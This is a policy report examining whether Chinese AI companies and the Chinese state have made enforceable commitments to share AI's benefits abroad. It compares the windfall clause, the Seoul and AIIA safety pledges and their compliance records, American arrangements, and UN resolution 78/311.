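# Chinese AI Laboratories, the Chinese State and Commitments to Share the Benefits of AI Internationally

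## What counts as a commitment to share the benefits of AI

International AI benefit sharing means passing on some of the gains from artificial intelligence to people outside the countries and companies that develop it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) uses the term for efforts to "support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits". United Nations bodies hope it will bring economic development and more technological independence to poorer countries, while the governments of leading AI countries also see it as a way to win allies and customers.

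Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no part in inventing it. They acknowledge that it is difficult to say who bears the duty, because human rights obligations at first fell mainly on states, while companies build most advanced AI. A claim is hard to enforce when no particular party has a duty to meet it. In a benefit-sharing commitment, a named party promises to pass on some of the gains from AI, as money, access or resources, to people outside its own country or firm. Such a commitment is narrower than the general moral claim and easier to check.

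### Why the promise has to come early, and from whom

Many proposals ask for this promise *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will control the most advanced AI. The reasoning comes from insurance, where people pool their money before they know who will fall ill. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, applies this reasoning to the United States and China. It supposes that each country gives itself a 50 percent chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the other could no longer resist. If both are risk-averse, each should prefer a guaranteed share of future resources to a gamble on getting everything or nothing.

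Suppose a state values its share of the future at the square root of the share's size. An even chance of having everything is then worth 0.5 to that state, while a guaranteed half is worth about 0.71. It would accept any guaranteed share above a quarter in place of the gamble, which leaves room for a deal before the race is decided. Once the race is over, the winner has nothing to insure against and the loser has little to offer. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* adds that deals made while no party knows the outcome tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power. It also warns that parties could sign away enormous stakes before they understand them, and suggests a cap on how much of the future anyone may stake.

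An early promise still binds only the parties that made it. Suppose four American laboratories contract to give away part of any enormous AI profits, but a company in Hangzhou that never signed earns those profits instead. People elsewhere would receive nothing, even though no one had broken a promise, because the four laboratories made only ordinary profits and the Hangzhou company had not agreed to share its own.

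This is why China is the main test case. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main countries at the frontier of AI, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as possible later entrants. An agreement among Western companies therefore leaves out one of the two countries where the gains from AI are most likely to end up. In China, either a company or the state itself could hold those gains, so a promise by one does not determine the other's obligations.

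### Money, access and the means to build AI

Dennis and colleagues sort the things that someone could share into financial proceeds, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to develop them.

Money could come from company profits, taxes, or dividends on shares in AI companies. Its great advantage is that recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, which may have nothing to do with AI. Sharing it is legally difficult because directors have duties to their shareholders, and politically difficult because people will object whether outsiders or local governments hand out such large sums.

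Access covers finished applications, interfaces that let other people's software use a model, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that others can run and adapt them. Recipients avoid the cost of developing a model but still need devices, electricity and an internet connection. Roughly a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access.

Building AI takes chips and the computing power they supply, data, skilled people, and knowledge of how to train a model. A country with these resources could make systems for its own languages, farms and clinics. The resources depend on one another, so a country gains little from a data centre if it has no engineers to use it, or from a public dataset if its developers have no computing power.

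The three differ in how easily the giver can take them back, which affects how much a promise is worth. A cash payment stays with the recipient, and published model weights are practically impossible to recall. Access to cloud computing and paid interfaces lasts only as long as the provider keeps them running. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if they are withdrawn.

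### Six questions, and the windfall clause

Whether a text obliges anyone to share the benefits of AI depends on six things: who must share, who receives, what is shared, how much, what triggers the duty, and what happens if the responsible party breaches it. The statement that AI should benefit all of humanity specifies only the recipients.

The windfall clause answers more of these questions than most proposals do. It is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away a rising share of its profits once they become extremely large. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) set out the idea in a short conference paper, *The Windfall Clause*, and want the clause in force before any company has a serious prospect of such profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) give a fuller version in a report of the same name.

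In that report, the company that signs the contract owes the duty to share, and the contract could extend this duty to its subsidiaries so that the company cannot avoid it by moving profits to them. The company pays money, possibly in the form of stock, to a "distributor", which is the other party to the contract and spends the funds or passes them on. The report leans towards a worldwide scheme, but leaves open whether states would get equal shares, whether the money would be divided by population, or whether poorer countries would come first. The duty begins when the company's annual pre-tax profits pass 0.1 percent of gross world product, the combined output of all the world's economies.

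The amount follows a schedule built like an income tax, in which each rate applies only to the profits inside its band. The report offers the schedule only as an illustration. The table applies it to a company whose profits equal 2.5 percent of gross world product (GWP).

| Band of profits (share of GWP) | Rate | Company's profits in the band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | 0.1% of GWP | 0 |
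| 0.1–1% | 1% | 0.9% of GWP | 0.009% of GWP |
| 1–10% | 20% | 1.5% of GWP | 0.300% of GWP |
| 10–100% | 50% | none | 0 |
| Total | | 2.5% of GWP | 0.309% of GWP |

The company owes 0.309 percent of gross world product, or about 12.4 percent of its profits. If gross world product is a round $100 trillion, the company earns $2.5 trillion and pays $309 billion a year. Companies with profits below 1 percent of gross world product owe very little under the clause. A company at 0.5 percent would give up 0.8 percent of its profits, which is no more than ordinary corporate charity. Apple's 2018 profits, at about 0.06 percent, would have triggered no payment.

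A company might sign because promising to pay a distant and unlikely debt costs little. The report gives the example of a company that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. It would then owe about $488 billion every year. Discounted at 10 percent a year and multiplied by the 1 percent chance, those payments had an expected cost of about $649 million in 2019, around 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. At a 10 percent chance, the cost is ten times as high. The companies most likely to earn such profits therefore have the most reason to refuse, which is why the report calls the project time-sensitive.

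O'Keefe and colleagues recount a poor precedent for relying on companies to share their profits voluntarily after earning them. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from the atomic bomb programme that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese had no contract under which to claim the money.

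Signing early makes the promise easier to give, but it does not guarantee that a company that succeeds will pay. The report argues that American courts would treat the clause as binding and that a distributor could sue over a breach. It also concedes that any company rich enough to owe serious money would be among the most powerful actors in the world, with the means to find loopholes or to bribe and threaten officials. As one precaution, it suggests giving distributors access to any AI that would help the company in court.

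Investors may also prefer companies that don't sign the clause, since signing works like a tax on future returns. The clause could then make a public-spirited company less likely to win. The report proposes that companies pay in stock and be allowed to issue new preferred shares that rank ahead of the charity's. It accepts that the project may not be worth pursuing if bad incentives can't be avoided.

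Western companies have not taken up the idea either. OpenAI came closest. It capped investors' returns, with any excess to go to its nonprofit parent, but dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure requires it to distribute profits above a set threshold.

The case for the clause is even weaker in China. The report calls its short section on Chinese company law preliminary because none of its authors is an expert in the field. Article 5 of the Company Law, as it stood then, required companies to "bear social responsibilities" and to accept supervision by the government and the public. O'Keefe and colleagues read this as an unenforceable aspiration, though one that favors corporate giving. This falls well short of showing that a Chinese court would make a leading company pay foreigners hundreds of billions of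 dollars. The payment schedule also stops working if the state holds the gains, because it is based on profit. The report's definition of a "firm" can include nations, but it notes that anything other than a for-profit company would need a different unit. A government may take its gains as military strength or cheaper public services, which don't appear on an income statement.

### Safety pledges, aid and sales

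A safety pledge concerns how a company handles the dangers of its own models. One example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), a set of voluntary company pledges announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Someone in Nairobi gains if such a pledge prevents a disaster, but it does not entitle them to a share of AI's benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh likewise distinguish between the claim to benefit from a technology and the claim to have its risks controlled.

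An agreement on AI risk can also contain a promise to share benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to offer AI resources and technology to states that are not at the frontier of AI, to encourage them to join such an agreement. The six questions apply only to the promise to share.

Development aid is harder to separate from benefit sharing, because an aid project that trains engineers or pays for computing power shares resources in the sense above. But aid is usually not linked to the donor's gains. If a country's AI profits grew a hundredfold, it would not have to give any more aid. Even a numerical target has little force when missing it has no consequences. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that. A government that pledges a stated sum for AI training abroad has still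 made a benefit-sharing commitment, but the sum is fixed and usually small compared with what advanced AI might earn.

Some treaties treat benefit sharing as an exchange. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which can be read crudely as payment for genetic resources. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) write that developing countries usually fail to obtain the benefits, including pandemic-related products, of research that uses their genetic material. They expect AI benefit sharing to follow a similar course, as another form of rivalry for influence between the United States and China.

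Ordinary sales abroad carry no promise beyond the contract with the customer, yet they may spread AI widely. By January 2025 the main American chatbots were available in most countries, and Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that markets will make deliberate sharing unnecessary. But sellers choose their markets and prices. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China, Russia and Iran. Moderate use of one leading model through its paid interface cost about $18 a month at the time, equal to 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia, though prices were falling fast. Export finance resembles aid but is close to trade. Between January 2020 and September 2023 the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers pay for American AI. Such financing helps the buyer and wins the sale for an American company.

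Any of these can do foreigners more good than a formal commitment. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and the company voluntarily opened the patent so that other carmakers could use the design without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. By contrast, the UN aid target is a stated duty, but most donors miss it. Obligation and effect therefore need to be judged separately. Obligation matters most where the giver can change its mind. Volvo could hardly have withdrawn the design, whereas a company that offers cheap access while it is looking for users can raise the price once it has them.

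### The Chinese companies and ministries

Several parts of the Chinese government speak on AI abroad. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates at the United Nations and publishes China's diplomatic positions. The Ministry of Science and Technology deals with foreign governments on research and has represented China at an AI summit. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry, the National Development and Reform Commission is the state's economic planner, and the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services, including chatbots. Since July 2026 there has also been a treaty to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that is legally distinct from the Chinese state.

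Six companies matter most on the other side of the ledger, and none of them can sign for the government.

- Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021, makes text and video models and consumer apps.
- 01.AI is the Beijing start-up that Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's China business, founded in 2023. It makes the Yi models.
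- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, began in 2023 with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer and became known worldwide in January 2025 for its R1 reasoning model.
- Moonshot, another Beijing start-up from 2023, develops the Kimi models.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group from Hangzhou, develops the Qwen models, and is the only one of the six for which AI is one business among many.

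## Safety pledges signed by Chinese companies

Five of these six companies have signed at least one public pledge on AI safety, and three have signed two. The Seoul Commitments date from May 2024. In December 2024, Chinese companies signed a domestic counterpart, the AI Safety Commitments (the AIIA Commitments), through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. Both pledges are about risk, but they are a natural place to look for a promise to share AI's benefits, because the companies made them in public and partly for a foreign audience, and each contains a line about using AI to solve large problems.

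| Company | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | May 2024 | December 2024 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek | not signed | December 2024 |
| Alibaba | not signed | December 2024 |
| Moonshot | not signed | not among the first signatories |

### Three Chinese signatories at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 companies: nine from the United States, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France and China. The Chinese company was Zhipu, whose chief executive, Peng Zhang, contributed a statement about the responsibility to align AI with human values. OpenAI's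 head of global affairs and the technology chief of G42, an Emirati company, both spoke of AI that "benefits all of humanity", a phrase that does not appear in the commitments.

Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory until 7 February 2025, when the British government added organisations to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as MiniMax, 01.AI, the chip designer Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic. The additions brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese, but people often still describe Zhipu as the only Chinese one. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, correctly counted one Chinese signatory ten days before the change.

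The other Chinese developers' reasons for not signing are less clear. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. He warns against interpreting their absence as a lack of interest, but does not report any company's own explanation.

Two of Singer's remarks about Chinese policy suggest possible reasons. Chinese officials often launch a domestic version of an international idea before they accept the original. For example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI risk, in November 2023. Singer also suggests that red lines, which are central to the Seoul text, could have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. It had cracked down on technology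 companies during the pandemic and was still worried about the lasting effects.

MiniMax and 01.AI signed the domestic pledge before the Seoul Commitments, while Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments first. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the domestic pledge but had not signed the Seoul Commitments by the summer of 2026, so the wider convergence that Singer hoped for at the Paris summit of February 2025 was only partial.

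### What the Seoul signatories promised

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it will find and control severe risks from its models. The text sets out what each company has to do in eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three "outcomes".

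Outcome 1 takes up most of the text and covers risk management. Each company promises to assess a model's dangers before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. The company must also set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and describe what it will do if a model crosses one. If no safeguard reduces the risk enough, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. It also promises to keep investing in its ability to do these things.

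Under Outcome 2, a single paragraph on accountability, the company pledges to assign people, responsibilities and resources to the work under Outcome 1 and to keep reviewing its internal rules.

Under Outcome 3, the company tells the public how it is carrying out the commitments, but may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. It shares more sensitive material with "trusted actors", including its home government, which the text defines as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. Zhipu's home government is therefore China's, and a ministry in Kenya, for example, has no claim to anything beyond what Zhipu publishes.

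Under the three outcomes, then, outsiders receive only information about risk. The clause closest to benefit sharing appears earlier, as the last of eight practices the companies affirm. It commits them to develop and deploy frontier AI to "help address the world's greatest challenges". The other practices include red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased model weights and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

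Unlike most statements about AI and humanity, this clause applies to named companies, including Zhipu. But its beneficiary is "the world", so no particular recipient can claim a share. A company must put its models to some use on an important problem, and one project would be enough. No event triggers this duty, and it does not grow with the company's success, so a company with a trillion dollars in profit owes no more than it did as a start-up. The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides no penalty for a breach and no body to hear complaints. They also cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A company that falls behind the leaders therefore owes nothing under the clause, even if its older models earn a great deal.

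If Zhipu trained a model that designed an effective malaria vaccine, then sold the vaccine at a price no African health ministry could afford, it would still have kept its Seoul commitment to use frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges. That commitment requires only that the company work on the problem, whereas its obligations under the windfall clause would depend on how much it earned from the vaccine.

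### The AIIA Commitments

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, provides the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. According to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, 17 companies endorsed the commitments on 24 December 2024. The group is much broader than the Chinese contingent at Seoul. Besides the five companies in the table, it includes Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, ByteDance's cloud business, and subsidiaries or parent companies of two state-owned telephone operators, China Telecom and China Mobile.

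The English translation in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) renders some signatories' names literally, with DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". It lists MiniMax under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu. A search for the companies' usual names can easily miss them.

The text has six commitments. Under Commitment I, a company appoints someone to lead its safety work, builds a team, sets "realistic" baselines for risk and manages risk from development to deployment. Commitment II covers testing, including red-teaming before each release or update and checks on how large models perform in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Under Commitment III, the company guards against poisoned training data and keeps users' files and business secrets from leaking. Under Commitment IV, it monitors its hardware and software,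 tests them for weaknesses and prepares for emergencies. Commitment V, on transparency, requires the company to disclose its safety measures and tell the public what its models can do, where they fail and what risks they carry.

Commitment VI concerns research on the risks of newer applications, including AI agents and robots. The signatories promise to share their findings with the public and to build AI that helps with "the most pressing challenges faced by society". The second promise is nearly the same as the Seoul clause, with "society" in place of "the world".

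The two pledges overlap a good deal, but they differ in ways that bear on how much each company gave up by signing.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external | Expert testing before release or update |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds, and no deployment if risk stays above them | "Realistic" baselines, with no promise to hold back a model |
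| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights | Detailed duties on data, hardware and software |
| Open-source release | Not mentioned | Appropriate safety measures |
| Transparency | Published framework, with further details for trusted actors | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities and limits |
| Large problems | "The world's greatest challenges" | "The most pressing challenges faced by society" |

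Commitment VI does slightly better than its Seoul counterpart on what companies share, because it covers research findings, a resource that other countries can use at almost no cost once it is published. An engineer in Nairobi could use a Chinese paper on controlling AI agents as easily as an engineer in Shenzhen. But the companies decide what and how much to publish, and the findings concern safety, which is only a small part of what a country needs to build or use AI. The line on open-source releases is similarly limited, since it applies only if a company chooses to publish a model.

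Observers disagree about what the resemblance between the two texts means. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, since some of the language is identical, and sees agreement emerging among leading developers in both countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the December pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence". The disagreement is partly about the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, so a promise of AI *anquan* can refer to runaway models or to leaked business data. Commitments III and IV are mostly about security. This dispute hardly matters for benefit sharing, because under either reading the companies promised to prevent harm.

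A more important difference is that the ministry backs the AIIA Commitments through CAICT. Concordia AI notes that they have no binding enforcement, but that this backing gives them a weight that a foreign summit cannot supply. According to Singer, recommendations from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 and an industry pledge on self-discipline became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, the commitments on testing and data security would be the most likely to become law, since an inspector can check them, whereas a regulator would struggle to measure how far a company had helped with society's pressing challenges.

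### The revision of July 2025

Seven months after the signing, a new version went further towards benefit sharing than either original. CAICT and several partners released this version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. It was published in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

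The first five commitments are nearly unchanged. Commitment VI no longer mentions agents, robots or "uncontrollable elements", and now includes a promise to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. Commitment VII, which is new, commits companies to taking part in international discussions of AI safety, exchanging experience of managing risk, and providing public education and skills training.

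In the English version, the training is meant to help bridge "the global intelligence divide", the gap between those who can use AI and those who cannot. The Chinese version has no word for "global", so the divide could equally be one within China, and a company could satisfy the Chinese text in full by training only Chinese workers. Similarly, the introduction refers to the trust of "the international community" in English but to the trust of society in Chinese. The framework does not specify which language prevails.

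Even going by the English text, Commitment VII promises little. It names skills training as a benefit and implies that some recipients would be abroad, but it doesn't specify an amount, a number of trainees or a date, and it sets no consequence for inaction. A company might fulfil it just by offering an online course in English. Still, this is the closest that a Chinese industry pledge has come to a benefit-sharing commitment, and it shows that its drafters thought the subject belonged in such a document.

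It is uncertain which companies have accepted the framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary, reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. That may be weaker evidence of a retreat than it sounds, because the framework names the network's members as its initiators, has no list of companies, and came with a plan for CAICT to work with existing signatories on putting it into practice. DeepSeek and other large companies had also disclosed that month how they were carrying out the original commitments.

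### What the signatories have done since

The simplest way to check whether a company has kept the Seoul Commitments is to see whether it has published its safety framework. Companies were due to publish by the Paris summit, which opened on Monday 10 February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments on Friday 7 February, three days before the summit opened.

None of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments when AI Frontiers assessed them later in 2025, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. In November, a table by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit that works on AI risks, listed Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), however, states that Zhipu has no published framework, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026 that includes the company's answers to a survey. The later entry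 is more reliable because it specifically recommends that Zhipu publish a full framework, and the earlier table probably counted something short of that.

The index covers nine developers but not MiniMax or 01.AI, so the 2025 judgement remains the latest on those two. A panel of seven experts gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D- overall and DeepSeek an F. None of the three has published a framework, although only Zhipu had promised one at Seoul. The panel thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the rules they operate under in China, and called Zhipu's reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it, though his signature does not commit the company. No chief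 executive of the other eight companies had signed the letter.

Seven of the nine companies in the index signed the Seoul Commitments, and five of those have published a framework. The other two are Zhipu and the French company Mistral, which received the lowest score of all, so nationality does not explain the whole pattern. China also has ample expertise. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, together with tests of Chinese and foreign models, though the laboratory had not signed either pledge.

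Compliance with the AIIA Commitments is harder to judge from outside. CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on topics such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for testing, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as models. This is more follow-up than most voluntary pledges receive. But the reports go to CAICT, a think tank under a Chinese ministry, and foreign governments have no part in the process.

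Chinese developers have binding duties under domestic law, but they owe them to the Chinese state. Rules on generative AI from 2023, for instance, require them to remove unlawful content, correct their models where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. For people abroad, the companies' record on the Seoul commitments is a better guide to whether they will keep voluntary promises, and that record is not encouraging. Zhipu promised a safety framework in 2024 and had not delivered it two years later, though a framework requires only some staff time and a small loss of freedom. Handing over a share of its profits would be a far greater sacrifice.

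### The company pledges in New Delhi

The summit after Paris, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, might have produced something closer to benefit sharing. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes it as moving the series away from theoretical hazards and towards spreading the benefits of AI around the world. Companies there announced a new set of voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that 13 frontier developers were involved.

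The companies make two pledges. The first is to gather evidence about how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and other questions. The second is to test how well their models work in different languages and local settings. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described the pledges as part of a perspective on AI governance led by the Global South (developing countries), according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).

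Both pledges could do some good abroad. A developer that tests its model in Swahili and finds that it gives bad medical advice has a reason to fix it, which would benefit Swahili speakers. But the companies did not promise to fix the problems they find, to offer the model at a price those speakers can afford or to pay for anything. They agreed to share information about use and performance, which is useful to a ministry of labour, but they did not agree to share the gains. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) grouped the two pledges under the heading of safety.

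Chinese companies seem to have played little part. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group, contrasts a limited Chinese presence with more visible delegations from the United States and its allies. Press accounts describe the signatories as global frontier companies and Indian firms. Even if a Chinese developer was among the 13 signatories, signing did not oblige it to give foreigners access or money.

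### The American comparison

No leading American laboratory has a duty to share its profits with the world either. OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns came closest. From 2019, the cap limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit parent. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

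Which arrangement is more generous depends on how large the profits become. If investors had put in $10 billion under the 100-fold cap, they could have received at most $1 trillion in total. This example leaves aside the right to further shares.

| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
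| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If OpenAI becomes very successful, the nonprofit will get more from its stake than it would have under the profit cap. If OpenAI earns the enormous profits for which O'Keefe and colleagues designed the windfall clause, the nonprofit would have received about three times as much under the cap. Neither arrangement names recipients abroad. The foundation's mission refers to all of humanity, but its board chooses where the money goes, and its first large commitment was $25 billion for health and for protection against the risks of AI. People in other countries may well benefit from that money, but they have no right to it.

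OpenAI's public policy proposals are even narrower. In 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the company suggested a public wealth fund that would give every American a direct stake in AI-driven growth. People in other countries, including those who use and pay for OpenAI's products, would get no stake.

Anthropic's co-founders, by contrast, have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The share is clear and could be worth a huge amount if Anthropic keeps growing. But the promise comes from seven individuals and commits neither the company nor its other investors. The founders choose the recipients and could keep their promise by giving only to causes in the United States. This is a far more definite offer of money than the Chinese pledges, but it is still philanthropy and gives people in other countries no new entitlement.

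American companies are well ahead of Chinese ones in publishing safety frameworks, but their voluntary promises have weakened as competition has grown. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced firm commitments of this kind with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. A company that voluntarily promised to share profits would face the same pressure, especially when its profits were largest and its rivals had made no such promise.

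### The stock market listings

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, Zhipu listed on 8 January and was the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. A company's prospectus discloses contracts that could materially reduce what shareholders receive. A windfall clause, which would oblige a company to give away part of its profits, would plainly be such a contract. The Seoul and AIIA pledges gave neither company anything of this kind to disclose, because they do not oblige the companies to pay anyone.

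The windfall clause would also have cost Zhipu little when it listed. The company's market value was then $7 billion, and the clause would have required a payment only after Zhipu made about $100 billion in profit in a single year, some 14 times that value. Investors would have lowered the price they were willing to pay very little for such a remote obligation, and they could have taken it into account if Zhipu had adopted the clause before the listing. Zhipu now has outside shareholders who bought shares without such a clause, and it is planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise more capital.

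## UN resolutions and summit declarations that China sponsored or endorsed

The Chinese government has gone further than Chinese companies in its written commitments. Since 2024 it has sponsored or endorsed several international texts about spreading the benefits of AI. The best known is UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which China led and the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. Capacity building here means the training, infrastructure, data and advice that help a country develop and use AI for itself.

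China and 27 other countries, mostly African and Asian states such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Indonesia, submitted the draft to the UN General Assembly in June. Another 114 had joined as sponsors by the day of adoption, including Russia and every member of the G7, among them the United States. India did not co-sponsor the resolution. That makes 142 sponsors, counting Equatorial Guinea and Gabon once each, although the Assembly's record lists them twice. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, counts 143 states that co-sponsored or supported the text. The difference hardly matters, because the Assembly's 193 members adopted the resolution without a vote.

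Sponsorship is also cheap. A sponsor signals that it approves of a text, but takes on no duty that other members don't have.

### What an Assembly resolution can oblige a state to do

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly make recommendations to member states. The Assembly can bind them only on a few matters inside the organisation, most importantly what each must pay towards the UN's budget. Fortune (2024) accordingly described both China's resolution and an earlier American one as non-binding.

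If the General Assembly had included an AI training programme in the UN's regular budget, every member would have been obliged to help pay for it, including China, which now covers about a fifth of that budget. In Resolution 78/311, the Assembly instead told UN agencies to work within their existing resources.

A recommendation can gain legal weight later. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that General Assembly resolutions can sometimes help to show that a rule of customary law exists or is emerging. But a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires them to. It would be hard to infer that belief from a text that mostly encourages governments to do more voluntarily.

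### The fifteen paragraphs

The operative part of a resolution follows the preamble and sets out what the Assembly wants done. In resolution 78/311, it has 15 paragraphs, each built around a verb.

| Paragraph | Verb | Addressee | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves | None | Bridge AI divides and increase cooperation on capacity building |
| 2 | Encourages | Member states and the "international community" | Include AI in national plans; increase financing and technical assistance |
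| 3 | Calls upon | International community | Create good conditions for cooperation, within international law |
| 4 | Calls upon | Member states | Form partnerships that widen access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills |
| 5 | Encourages | Member states, especially richer ones | Provide more training, technology transfer, joint research and AI centres |
| 6 | Calls upon | International community | Provide a fair and non-discriminatory business environment |
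| 7 | Encourages | Member states | Weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI; protect languages; counter bias |
| 8 | Encourages | Governments, companies and others | Remove barriers facing women, the poor, rural people and other groups |
| 9 | Calls upon | UN agencies | Offer tailored assistance within their resources |
| 10 | Calls upon | Other international bodies and lenders | Strengthen capacity building within their resources |
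| 11 | Encourages | Member states, especially developing ones | Use the help that international bodies offer |
| 12 | Supports | United Nations | Coordinate development cooperation |
| 13 | Calls upon | UN system | Cooperate through voluntary frameworks, among other means |
| 14 | Looks forward to | None | A report by UN advisers and further talks |
| 15 | Requests | Secretary-General | Report on the challenges developing countries face |

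"Resolves" is the strongest verb, but paragraph 1 sets an aim without making any government responsible for it. The only deadline in the operative text is in paragraph 15, where the Assembly asks the Secretary-General, who carries out its requests, to report during the session that began in September 2025, again "within existing resources". The operative text specifies no sum of money and names no country as a provider.

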